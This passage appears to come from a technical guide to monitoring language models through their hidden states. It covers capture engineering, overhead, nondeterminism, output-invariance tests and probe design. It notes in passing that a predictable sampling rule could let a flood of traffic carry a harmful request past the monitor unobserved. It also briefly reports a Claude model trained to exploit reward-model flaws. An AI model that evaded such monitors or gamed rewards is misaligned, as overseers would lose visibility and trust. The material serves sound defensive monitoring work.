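One solution is to switch off the recordings, called CUDA graphs, as Undercurrent does on vLLM, but this slows generation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that CUDA graphs made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.26 times as fast on an Nvidia H100 GPU with one request at a time, by removing about 3 milliseconds from each step. The alternative is to include the copying in the recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does this by default. It sets aside fixed buffers in GPU memory, and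 each replay of the graph fills them with new hidden states.

Recorded sensors can fail too. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, used probes that read the results a model stores for attention rather than its hidden states. To save time, they used an ordinary Python condition to sample one call in 64. But Python ran only during recording, so the condition was checked once for each graph, and the result fixed whether that graph contained the probe. In one test the probes collected nothing during the workload. The acceptance check still passed because it found samples from all 28 layers that dated from start-up, before the recording began.

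Adding a counter on the GPU that goes up with every replay fixed the check. Averages also come out too high if the sum is on the GPU and the count is on the CPU, because the count freezes at recording while the sum keeps growing.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) describes training small decoders at 482 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on this scale often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The hooks run again during the recomputation, so they would record the same hidden states twice. To prevent this, the researchers' code sets a flag while the model recomputes, and the hooks skip their work when the flag is set. The same duplication can happen during ordinary generation if the hooks don't check for it, because an engine that runs short of memory may drop a request's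 stored results and process its tokens again.

**Models on several GPUs.** The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers often divide each layer's arithmetic among several. Suppose two GPUs each compute part of a feed-forward result, and for one number in it, the first GPU gets 0.3 and the second gets 0.2. A hook that reads the first GPU before they add their parts gets 0.3 instead of the full value, 0.5. After the addition, both GPUs hold 0.5, so a hook on each would save the same result twice.

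The interpretability company Goodfire ran into this problem with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters that it ran on eight GPUs. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that the company's engineers read the residual stream only after the GPUs had combined their results, so they didn't have to assemble the pieces. *vLLM-Lens* does the same and saves the copy from one GPU in each group. Some quantities are never combined during the pass. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes capturing the inputs to attention from a model on two GPUs. Each GPU saved its own share of the attention heads, and the researchers joined the shares afterwards. Undercurrent's developer has tested its vLLM version with only one worker process, and the library will not run with several unless the operator overrides the check.

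### Waiting for the sensor or running it alongside

Once the right vector has reached the sensor, the engine can either wait for the reading or carry on. An inline sensor makes it wait. Khatri estimates the delay per generated token as

$$\Delta \approx \sum_{e} m_e \,(t_{\text{copy}} + t_e)$$

where $m_e$ is the number of hidden states that sensor $e$ reads in the step, $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the time to copy one of them to the CPU, and $t_e$ is the time the sensor takes to compute a reading. Eight sensors that each read one hidden state and take 0.16 milliseconds add about 1.3 milliseconds per token, plus the copying. Over a 1,000-token memo, that comes to 1.3 seconds. The model's size affects the delay only through the length of the vectors and the number of layers the operator chooses to read.

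The formula assumes that the sensor always returns a reading. In case it hangs or crashes, the operator can set a time limit and choose whether generation then continues without a reading (the sensor "fails open") or stops (it "fails closed"). The law firm would probably let a memo continue if the citation probe failed, and mark it as unchecked. For a sensor that detects requests to forge court orders, stopping may be safer.

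A sensor that times out on every token would still delay each token by the full time limit. After five failures in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the sensor to its default inline mode. In that mode, according to Khatri, the engine waits as long as the sensor takes. The switch may help with a sensor that crashes immediately, but it seems to make things worse for one that is slow.

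On vLLM, even an inline sensor can't always act before the next token. The engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears after the sensor requests a stop. If the engine runs in a separate process, the hidden states may also reach the sensor up to one step late. Pausing the engine for one user's sensor delays everyone else's reply, because all the requests in a batch go through the model together. For services with many simultaneous users, Khatri recommends either the default inline mode or asynchronous sensors, but only asynchronous sensors avoid the delay, because the default mode still makes the engine wait for each reading.

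An asynchronous sensor reads from a queue while the model keeps generating. Undercurrent gives each sensor a separate queue for each request, so the hidden states arrive in order and users' data doesn't mix. By default, a queue holds 32 hidden states. If the sensor is slower than the model, the queue fills up, and the operator has to choose between dropping entries and making the model wait. Dropping the oldest entry keeps the sensor close to the current token, while dropping the newest preserves the entries already in the queue. Blocking the model until there is space keeps every entry, but the sensor is then no longer truly asynchronous.

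### Undercurrent's measurements

Khatri measured these effects with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a laptop CPU. Each test used the same 16 prompts of 64 tokens, generated exactly 64 tokens for each, and ran three times. Without sensors, the model produced 21.3 tokens per second, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between repeats. With one to eight sensors attached, speeds ranged from 3.7% slower to 6.4% faster. Sensors can't make a model faster, so differences of this size are noise, and Khatri doesn't claim an overall figure based on them.

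Timing the sensors themselves was more informative. Computing a vector's length took about 0.024 milliseconds, and running a small neural network with random weights took about 0.16 milliseconds. Eight such networks running inline added 1.28 milliseconds, or 2.7%, to a step of about 47 milliseconds, which agrees with the formula.

Khatri tested what happens when a queue fills by attaching a slow asynchronous sensor whose queue held only four entries. The sensor took 100 milliseconds per hidden state, about twice as long as the model took per token.

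| When the queue is full | Hidden states read | Dropped | Tokens per second | Time to last token (s) | Time until the sensor finishes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | – | 21.3 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| Drop oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| Drop newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 | 2.69 | 3.11 |
| Block | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 | 5.96 | 6.44 |

The totals cover 16 replies of 64 tokens each. The model never takes a reply's last token as input, so each reply gives only 63 hidden states, and 16 × 63 = 1,008. In the 2.7 seconds that one reply took, the slow sensor could read about 27 hidden states, and it then finished the four left in the queue. That makes about 31 of the 63, roughly the half shown in the table. Blocking saved every hidden state but cut generation speed by more than half.

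Losing half the hidden states may do little harm to a sensor that averages over a whole reply, but it could be serious for the citation probe, because the name of an invented case takes up only a few tokens.

### What copying costs on a GPU

Khatri hadn't run the GPU benchmarks and makes no claim about GPU performance. The laptop figures probably understate the relative slowdown on a GPU, which needs much less time per token. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 7 milliseconds per token in light use. Adding the same 1.28 milliseconds would slow generation by 18%, not counting the time to copy the vectors.

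Yu and colleagues tested ordinary PyTorch hooks on an H100 with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Reading seven points in every layer added 34% to 60% to the running time. The researchers' own system, DMI-Lib, added 0.4% to 6.8% while collecting the same data. It added about 6% on average when vLLM was serving a stream of requests.

DMI-Lib copies hidden states in two stages. During the model's pass, a kernel inside the CUDA graph copies each vector to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is quick because the data never leaves the GPU. A separate program then moves the copies to the CPU while the model continues computing. When the researchers replaced the GPU stage with ordinary Python hooks, the overhead per generated token rose from 5% to 64% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the increase was extra computing time, not time spent moving data, so ordinary hooks seem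 to be slow mainly because they break the engine's optimizations.

Copying a large amount of data can slow a model substantially. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded the connection between GPU and CPU by reading data from 325 points, including the large attention-weight tables, while the model processed only prompts. Running time rose by 575% to 726%.

In a similar test, leaving some requests unobserved cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. Undercurrent drops individual entries from each queue, whereas DMI-Lib drops all of a request's hidden states together. The requests DMI-Lib keeps therefore have complete records, which suits a sensor that follows a reply from beginning to end, but the operator has no hidden states from the dropped requests. If the dropping rule is predictable, someone who can flood the service with traffic might get a harmful request through unobserved.

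Other GPU results support this. When Wei and colleagues first built their attention-memory probes into the CUDA graphs, the probes cut a 7-billion-parameter model's throughput by 53%. After they merged each probe's many small kernels into one, reading all 28 layers cut throughput by 10%, and reading a single layer cut it by 0.9%, which was within the noise. *vLLM-Lens* slowed vLLM by about 20% in the test on the 30-billion-parameter model. These figures aren't a fair basis for ranking the systems because they come from different models, workloads and kinds of data. They do suggest that the law firm could read one layer without slowing its model much, provided its engineers avoid ordinary hooks.

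*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) goes further and compiles the sensors into the serving engine along with the model. An operator can then switch each sensor on or off for individual requests, and inactive sensors added no measurable overhead. The system also exposes attention weights. Fast attention code normally never writes these weights to main GPU memory, where a hook could copy them, so *OrigaMI* modifies the attention code itself.

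Copying also works on the largest open models. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. Goodfire saved one layer's hidden states from Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. The data took up about 33 terabytes after compression, and each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire used replay, so it didn't need CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up token-by-token generation. That speed is for collecting training data for sensors, and a live monitor on the same model might be much slower.

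### Protecting the stored copies

Hidden states can reveal users' text. Before the first layer, a Llama model's hidden state is the token's entry in the vocabulary table, so anyone with the table can look up the token. Hidden states from later layers are harder to read, but the natural language autoencoders described earlier can turn them into sentences about what the model is processing. If the law firm saves hidden states from a client's question, the file needs the same protection as the question.

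Monitoring doesn't always require such a file. Undercurrent's logs record the size and number format of each vector instead of its contents, and the part that sends results to other servers removes the prompt text by default. Khatri also recommends that operators tell users what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it. The readings are sensitive even without the vectors. A log entry showing that a named client's question scored 0.9 for forgery could harm that client, particularly if the sensor was wrong.

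## Checking that the outputs are unchanged

A small coding mistake can let the law firm's citation probe change a memo, even though the probe is designed to send nothing back into the model. Probes usually standardize a hidden state before applying their weights, by subtracting an average from each number and dividing by a typical spread. If the engineer writes `h -= mean` without first copying the vector, PyTorch overwrites the vector in the model's memory, and layer 17 starts from the altered version. Writing `h - mean` puts the result in new memory and leaves the original unchanged.

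A sensor can also change the outputs by drawing from the random number generator that the model uses to choose tokens. Suppose the seed fixes the next three draws at 0.31, 0.84 and 0.12, and the sensor takes one to decide whether to read the current token. The model then chooses its next token with 0.84 instead of 0.31, and every later draw shifts by one. Giving the sensor its own generator prevents this. Greedy selection draws no random numbers, so testing with it alone would not reveal the mistake.

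Monitoring can change a model's outputs even when the code has no bugs. An ordinary hook runs only if the engine switches off CUDA graphs, and without them the engine runs more slowly and may use different kernels for the same arithmetic. A sensor that takes up GPU memory or time can also change which requests share a batch. Both changes leave the mathematics the same but can alter the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds after each addition, a different order can give a different sum.

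### How rounding changes a word

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the result of the addition is rounded to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

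Much smaller errors can change a word if two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the scores of tokens A and B are each the sum of three numbers. The exact totals are 10.08 for A and 10.02 for B.

| Order of addition | A: 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 | B: 10.1 − 0.04 − 0.04 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 10.0 | 10.1 | B |
| The two small numbers first | 10.1 | 10.0 | A |

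The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the reply may differ too. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy selection, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

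A language model's reply can depend on how busy the server is, because the number of requests in the batch can change how a kernel divides up its sums. When there are many rows to process, the kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When there are too few rows to keep every core busy, it may split each long sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this for language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits every time.

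Other parts of the setup can also change the outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports significant differences in replies after changes in the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. *DiFR* (2025) describes a cause specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The sub-networks can have limited capacity, so which ones process one user's token may depend on other users' tokens in the batch.

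*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often changing only the batch size alters the output. It tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy selection and batches of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used to run language models, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of prompts, and 25% of the replies had diverged by the twentieth token. In float16, which keeps three more binary digits and so rounds eight times as finely, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. With 32-bit numbers, no replies diverged. The batches were small, and a production server that mixes requests of all lengths might use other kernels, so its rates could differ.

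Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation by adding each token's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman replies were identical, but generation was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 with a later one. *CoRun* describes a method with less overhead, based on padding. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in the batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same, so an engine that pads batches to a constant shape has to handle only a few operations differently.

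### A test for the law firm

The firm's engineers can check the probe by running the same prompts through the assistant four times.

| Run | What the engine does | What a new difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor absent | Generates normally | – |
| Sensor absent, repeated | Generates normally | Natural variation |
| Sensor attached but empty | Loads the hooks, but reads nothing | The hooks changed the execution mode or the batches |
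| Sensor active | Computes readings, with all alarms disconnected | The sensor wrote to the model's memory, used its random numbers or changed the batches |

All four runs need the same weights, prompts, seeds, number format and type of GPU, and as far as possible the same batches. The engineers need the empty run to tell a fault in the probe from a change in kernels that any hook would cause. Khatri's benchmark for Undercurrent already includes absent, empty and active runs, but it compares their speed, not their outputs.

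At each step, the engineers should save the chosen token and the logits, which are the scores for the whole vocabulary before softmax. Comparing the tokens shows whether the client would read different text, and comparing the logits also reveals changes too small to alter a token in this test but large enough to alter one elsewhere. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) uses both measures for a related problem, checking whether a model continues in the same way from saved attention results. It reports the most likely token at each position and the largest absolute difference in logits.

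Once two replies differ by a token, their later logits can't be compared, because the model is continuing different texts. The engineers should stop the comparison there and note how far apart the logits of the top two tokens were. If they were almost tied, rounding is the likely cause. If one token was clearly ahead and the sensor run chose another, something is probably wrong with the code.

The repeated run without a sensor shows how often the assistant's output changes when no sensor is present. Suppose the first token differs on 2.1% of prompts, as in Khatri's bfloat16 test. In 3,000 prompts, that is about 63 mismatches, with a standard deviation of about 8. The comparison with the active sensor would also show about 63 if the sensor had no effect. Since the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 11, a sensor that changed another 15 replies could easily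 go unnoticed.

It is therefore better to run the main test with batch-invariant kernels, where the expected number of mismatches is zero and even one is a reason to investigate. But most services use other kernels in production, and the exact test would miss a fault that appears only with those, so engineers should also run the noisier comparison in the production setup.

### What zero mismatches means

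If a sensor changes a share $p$ of replies, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 3,000 prompts finds no mismatches, we can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.1%. A service that writes a million replies a day could still have up to about 1,000 altered replies a day. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts with no mismatches. One unexplained mismatch among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

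The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those in actual use. We learn little about 20-page contracts from testing 3,000 short questions, or about other prompts from repeating one 3,000 times. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, sent pairs of identical prompts through a busy vLLM server to check whether their safety sensors made the same decision on both. With ordinary kernels, the decisions of probe-based sensors differed in 0.8% to 6.3% of the pairs. With batch-invariant kernels, the decisions agreed in all 5,964 pairs. If the pairs were independent, this would give an upper bound of about 0.05% on the disagreement rate, but they came from only 852 distinct prompts. Counting each prompt once raises the bound to 0.35%.

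A sensor that never runs would also pass the test. Before looking at the mismatches, the engineers should therefore confirm that the active run produced a reading for every token it was supposed to cover. Wei and colleagues always check coverage first, then whether the readings have a plausible size, and then whether they fall within known mathematical limits. They adopted this order after three of their probes finished normally but produced wrong numbers. One had overwritten its own records, another had read memory that the program had never filled, and the third was attached to code that the model didn't use.

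Zhang and colleagues make this check for each request. Whenever their system copies a vector, it records the current step number and later compares that number with the expected one, so a copy from an earlier step doesn't pass as a new reading. When the researchers removed the capture code after start-up, the system detected the failure in all 384 affected requests and returned a refusal.

### The checks in "Before the Choice"

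*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes its checks in more detail than most probing papers. It tests whether the hidden states of Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, contain information about paths the model did not choose. The model picked action A or B in each of 4,800 small puzzles. Just before each answer, Sion saved 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each.

Each time, Sion replayed 20 cases and required the results to match bit for bit. Sion also recomputed the logits, once from the final hidden state saved before the model's last normalization step and once from the one saved after it. The choice between A and B had to stay the same, and no logit in the vocabulary could differ from the original by more than 0.25. All 20 replays matched on both main sets of puzzles, and the largest logit difference was 0.205.

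The first attempt stopped because of a near-tie. The recomputed logits were within the tolerance and the choice between A and B was the same, but a different token had the highest logit in the full vocabulary. Sion discarded the data, changed the rules so the program would log such near-ties instead of stopping, and reran everything. The new run logged four near-ties, and a run on a second set of 4,800 puzzles logged seven. It is sensible to set the rule for near-ties before the main run, since anyone who writes it after seeing the mismatches will be tempted to excuse too many.

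A tolerance of 0.25 is not especially strict. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit in that range can be off by two steps. If one token's logit rose by 0.25 and another's fell by 0.25, the odds between them would change by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which could easily change which token is more likely when the two are close.

A later experiment includes an exact check that takes almost no extra work. Sion wrote pairs of puzzles that were identical up to a certain line. Later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so the hidden states before that line should be the same for both puzzles. They were bitwise identical in all 1,000 pairs.

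These checks are good evidence that the saved vectors are accurate and repeatable, but they can't replace a run without the capture code. A hook that subtracted the same average from layer 16 every time would pass the bitwise replays. It would also pass the reconstruction test, because the final hidden state and the logits would both come from the altered computation. The earlier comparison of captured vectors between two engines can't replace that run either, since it checks the sensor's input and not the model's output. And by the formula above, 20 clean replays only rule out a failure rate higher than 14%.

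### Reading during the reply, afterwards, or from another model

The firm could avoid most of this testing by keeping the sensor separate from the model while the model generates output. It can do this in three ways, which offer different guarantees.

| Design | Can the sensor change the reply? | Which hidden states does it read? | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-pass sensor | Yes, through faulty code or different rounding | The ones that produced the reply | During generation |
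| Replay of the finished text | No, the reply is already complete | A close copy of the originals | After the reply |
| Separate observer model | No, if it has its own hardware | The observer's own | After the text it reads |

When a sensor reads hidden states during the same pass that generates the output, the guarantee that it leaves the output unchanged is only as reliable as the test of its code. This design excludes probes trained together with added adapter weights, because those weights alter the model.

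A replay can't change a reply that already exists. It should run on a separate machine, because otherwise it may change how the requests of users who are still waiting are batched, which could change their replies. It has to use the saved tokens, including the hidden system prompt. If the firm instead asked the assistant to write the memo again, rounding might lead to a different memo.

Even with the right tokens, a replay doesn't reproduce the hidden states exactly, because it processes the whole text at once, while the original run produced one token at a time. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) measures this difference in a model that feeds a hidden state back into the next step along with each token, so the text alone isn't enough for an ordinary replay. When the researchers supplied the recorded hidden states and processed all the tokens in parallel, the keys and values stored for attention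 still differed from the originals by about 1% in bfloat16.

Differences of this size seem to have little effect on a probe's verdicts. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the hidden states by roughly 1% and changed 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on prompts. At the twentieth generated token, with all the number formats pooled, 0.15% of verdicts changed when the two runs had produced the same tokens at every position checked, and 12.9% changed when they had not. These probes detected spam and judged whether film reviews were positive. Khatri expects safety probes with very low false positive rates to be more sensitive to such differences. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri recommends batch-invariant generation or a deterministic replay.

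If the firm's provider used batch-invariant kernels and kept the hardware and software the same, an investigator could verify a replay exactly. *DiFR* notes that a single rerun should then give identical logits or tokens, so any difference would show that something had changed.

A firm can monitor an assistant's replies with a second language model, called an observer, even without access to the assistant's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* tests this design on replies that are supposed to rely only on documents supplied with the question. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished reply, but writes nothing. The researchers average the observer's hidden states over the reply's tokens at a middle layer, compress the average to 512 numbers, and train a linear classifier to predict whether the reply contains anything the documents don't support.

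The classifiers were trained on 15,090 labelled replies. On 2,700 new replies by six models, they reached an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Reading a reply took about 60 milliseconds with the smaller observer and 198 with the larger. Asking the four observers directly whether the reply contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The researchers tried only one wording of that question, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

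A classifier trained on six writers might have learned their habits, so the researchers left each writer out of the training data in turn. In one version, they also kept every test document out of training. On average, leaving a writer out hardly changed performance, and the results were precise enough to put the average drop at no more than about 0.02. The classifier might also have relied on length, since ranking replies by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. But when the researchers compared only replies of similar length, the best classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

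The headline figures somewhat overstate performance because some writers made far more errors than others, and a classifier gets credit for ranking a typical reply from an unreliable model above one from a reliable model. AUROC averaged 0.857 within single writers and was 0.811 for GPT-4, which made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its replies. All six writers date from 2023. The observer's setup also needs to stay the same between training and testing. When the researchers accidentally used different number formats for the two, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

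The study doesn't compare the observer with a probe on the writer's own hidden states, so it can't show how much accuracy the firm would lose by using the observer. The loss may be small for invented citations, because the evidence is in the memo and the documents. An observer is less suitable for detecting deception, because it may not be able to tell a lie from a mistake.

### When a reading leads to action

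None of these guarantees hold once someone acts on a reading. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sensors on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with the sensors' actions suppressed and once with refusals switched on. Refusals cut the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, from 39.4% to 3.3%. They also raised the share of safe requests refused in another test from 0.8% to 3.1%. The sensors did not change the model's computation in either run, but the refusals would have changed the replies many users received.

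An alarm that stops generation can cut off nearly all of an answer. In a demonstration with GPT-2, Khatri applied a probe for toxic language to the last prompt token. The probe gave an insulting prompt a score of 0.991, and the software stopped the reply after a single token, a line break, when up to 20 were allowed.

Using a sensor to choose among complete replies has a less visible effect. Suppose one memo in five contains an invented case, and the assistant writes four independent drafts for every question. If a perfect sensor chose a clean draft whenever there was one, the client would receive a bad memo only when all four drafts were bad. This would cut the error rate from 20% to 0.16%, yet every draft would pass the unchanged-output test. An imperfect sensor would also favour drafts with invented citations that it failed to detect.

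The firm can measure such effects by comparing what clients receive with the alarms connected and disconnected. Effects that come through training are harder to isolate. If the provider removes flagged conversations from its training data, or rewards the assistant for low readings, all four runs of the firm's test would use the retrained weights. Their outputs could match perfectly even though the sensor had helped change how the assistant writes.

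## Turning a hidden state into a reading

The law firm's software can now copy the 4,096 numbers in the assistant's hidden state at layer 16 after the last token of *Harlow v. Brandt*. Nobody at the firm can act on these numbers directly, so the sensor has to convert them into a reading. The reading is usually a single score, in this case an estimate of how likely the citation is to be invented. Some newer tools produce words instead.

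### The linear probe

Most monitoring research uses the linear probe, which statisticians know as logistic regression. It adds a constant $b$ to the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$ and passes the total through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

For a hidden state of only three numbers, suppose the weights are $w = (0.8, -0.5, 0.3)$, the constant is $b = -0.2$ and the hidden state is $h = (1.5, 0.4, -0.6)$. The total is

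$$1.20 - 0.20 - 0.18 - 0.20 = 0.62$$

and the sigmoid turns 0.62 into about 0.65. A total of 0 would give exactly 0.5.

Training finds the weights. For $N$ examples with hidden states $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ (1 for an invented citation, 0 for a real one), the software minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the probe gives high scores to invented citations and low scores to real ones. In the example, a score of 0.65 gives a loss of $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.43$ if the citation is invented and $-\ln 0.35 \approx 1.05$ if it is real. To reduce the loss, each training step moves the weights by a small multiple of $(y - p)\,h$. With an invented citation and a step size of 0.1, the weights become about (0.85, −0.49, 0.28), $b$ rises to about −0.17, and the score for the same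 hidden state rises from 0.65 to 0.68.

The second part of the loss, the regularization, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Once the classes are separated, making all the weights larger reduces the loss further, so training pushes every score towards 0 or 1. Engineers try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that works best on examples held out of training.

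The engineer can also fold the standardization step from the last section into the probe's weights and bias. If training subtracted a mean $m_j$ from each number and divided by a spread $s_j$, the engineer can divide each original weight $w_j$ by $s_j$ and subtract $\sum_j w_j m_j / s_j$ from $b$. The probe then works on raw hidden states, without a separate subtraction that could overwrite the model's memory.

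A score of 0.65 means a 65% chance that a citation is invented only if invented citations are as common in use as they were in training. Suppose half the training citations were invented, but only 1% of the citations in the firm's real memos are. The score corresponds to odds of 1.86 to 1. Dividing those odds by 99 corrects for the difference and gives a chance of about 1.8% that the citation is invented.

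### Averages and angles

An even simpler detector needs no training. Its weights are the difference between the average hidden state of the invented citations and that of the real ones. This difference-of-means direction takes little computation to find from a handful of examples, and it can't fit random labels as closely as an unregularized probe can.

But the difference of means does not account for how much each number varies. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and both are higher by 1 on average for invented citations. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second has a standard deviation of 2. The difference of means gives both the same weight, so the noise in the second obscures the signal in the first. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the difference of means has an AUROC of about 0.76. Dividing each weight by that number's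 variance gives the first number 100 times the weight of the second and raises the AUROC above 0.99. A linear probe can learn this weighting, given enough examples. When all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount, the difference of means is the best direction.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. The detector measures the angle between a hidden state and the average, or centre, of each class:

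$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

If the centre for invented citations is (1, 0, −1) and the centre for real citations is (1, 1, 0), the hidden state from the example has a similarity of 0.89 to the first and 0.81 to the second, so the detector chooses "invented". Doubling the hidden state would leave both similarities unchanged but raise the linear probe's score from 0.65 to 0.81. Ignoring length helps if length varies for reasons unrelated to the target, but discards useful information if length is informative.

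Cosine similarities can be misleading when all the hidden states share a large common component. For example, adding 10 to the first number of the hidden state and both centres changes the similarities to 0.999 and 0.997, although the distances between the three points stay the same. Subtracting the overall average from a copy of the hidden state before computing the similarities corrects this.

### When a weighted sum is not enough

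A weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state cannot detect a mismatch between two of them. Suppose one number is +1 if the client's dispute is in England and −1 if it is in the United States, another number does the same for the cited case, and the firm wants an alarm when the two disagree. Whatever weights the firm chooses, the two mismatches have the same average score as the two matches, so no threshold can separate them. The product of the two numbers does detect a mismatch, because it is −1 for every mismatch and +1 for every match.

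A small neural network can learn such combinations. It computes, say, 64 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results. This takes about 64 times as much computation as a linear probe, but still very little compared with running a model with billions of parameters. The network has many more weights than a linear probe, so it needs more labelled examples, and its weights are harder to interpret.

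Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add products to the linear probe directly. Their classifier starts with the usual weighted sum, then adds a term for pairs of numbers, another for triples, and so on. A table of weights for every pair among 4,096 numbers would have nearly 17 million entries, so they build each term from a few learned directions $u_r$:

$$s = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]}\left(u_r^{[k]} \cdot h\right)^k$$

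The terms are trained one at a time, with the earlier ones frozen, so the operator can stop after any term and still have a working classifier. Stopping after the first term leaves exactly the linear probe. The software can also decide when to stop case by case. With a cut-off of 0.2, it accepts scores below 0.2 or above 0.8 immediately and computes the next term only for those in between. For the example's score of 0.65, it would go on to compute the term for pairs.

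The researchers trained these classifiers to recognize harmful prompts in four models of up to 30 billion parameters, using hidden states averaged over each prompt. They used WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples. The polynomial matched or beat neural networks of the same size. Its largest gains in accuracy, for particular categories of harm in certain models, were 10% over a linear probe and 6% over a neural network. Stopping early on clear cases performed about as well as computing every term, and on average used only slightly more weights than the linear probe. A firm with only 50 confirmed inventions to train on should not expect the same gains from a more complex probe.

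### Sparse features and single neurons

Each number in a hidden state usually contributes to many concepts, so the weights of a linear probe don't reveal much about what it detects. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

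ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder uses few features at a time. Training needs no labels, but someone then has to work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

A linear probe can use the features as its input in place of $h$. Such a probe can be about as accurate as one on raw hidden states, but accuracy alone rarely justifies the extra machinery. The advantage is that people can inspect which features the probe relies on. If inspection showed that the citation probe relied mainly on a feature for Latin phrases, the firm would know about the problem before the first false alarm. A June 2026 update from Anthropic describes a "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder, whose features can serve as probes on other transcripts.

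A feature probe fails if the autoencoder never learned the relevant feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score replies during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They gave an investigating agent a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. The autoencoder supplied features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any version of the test.

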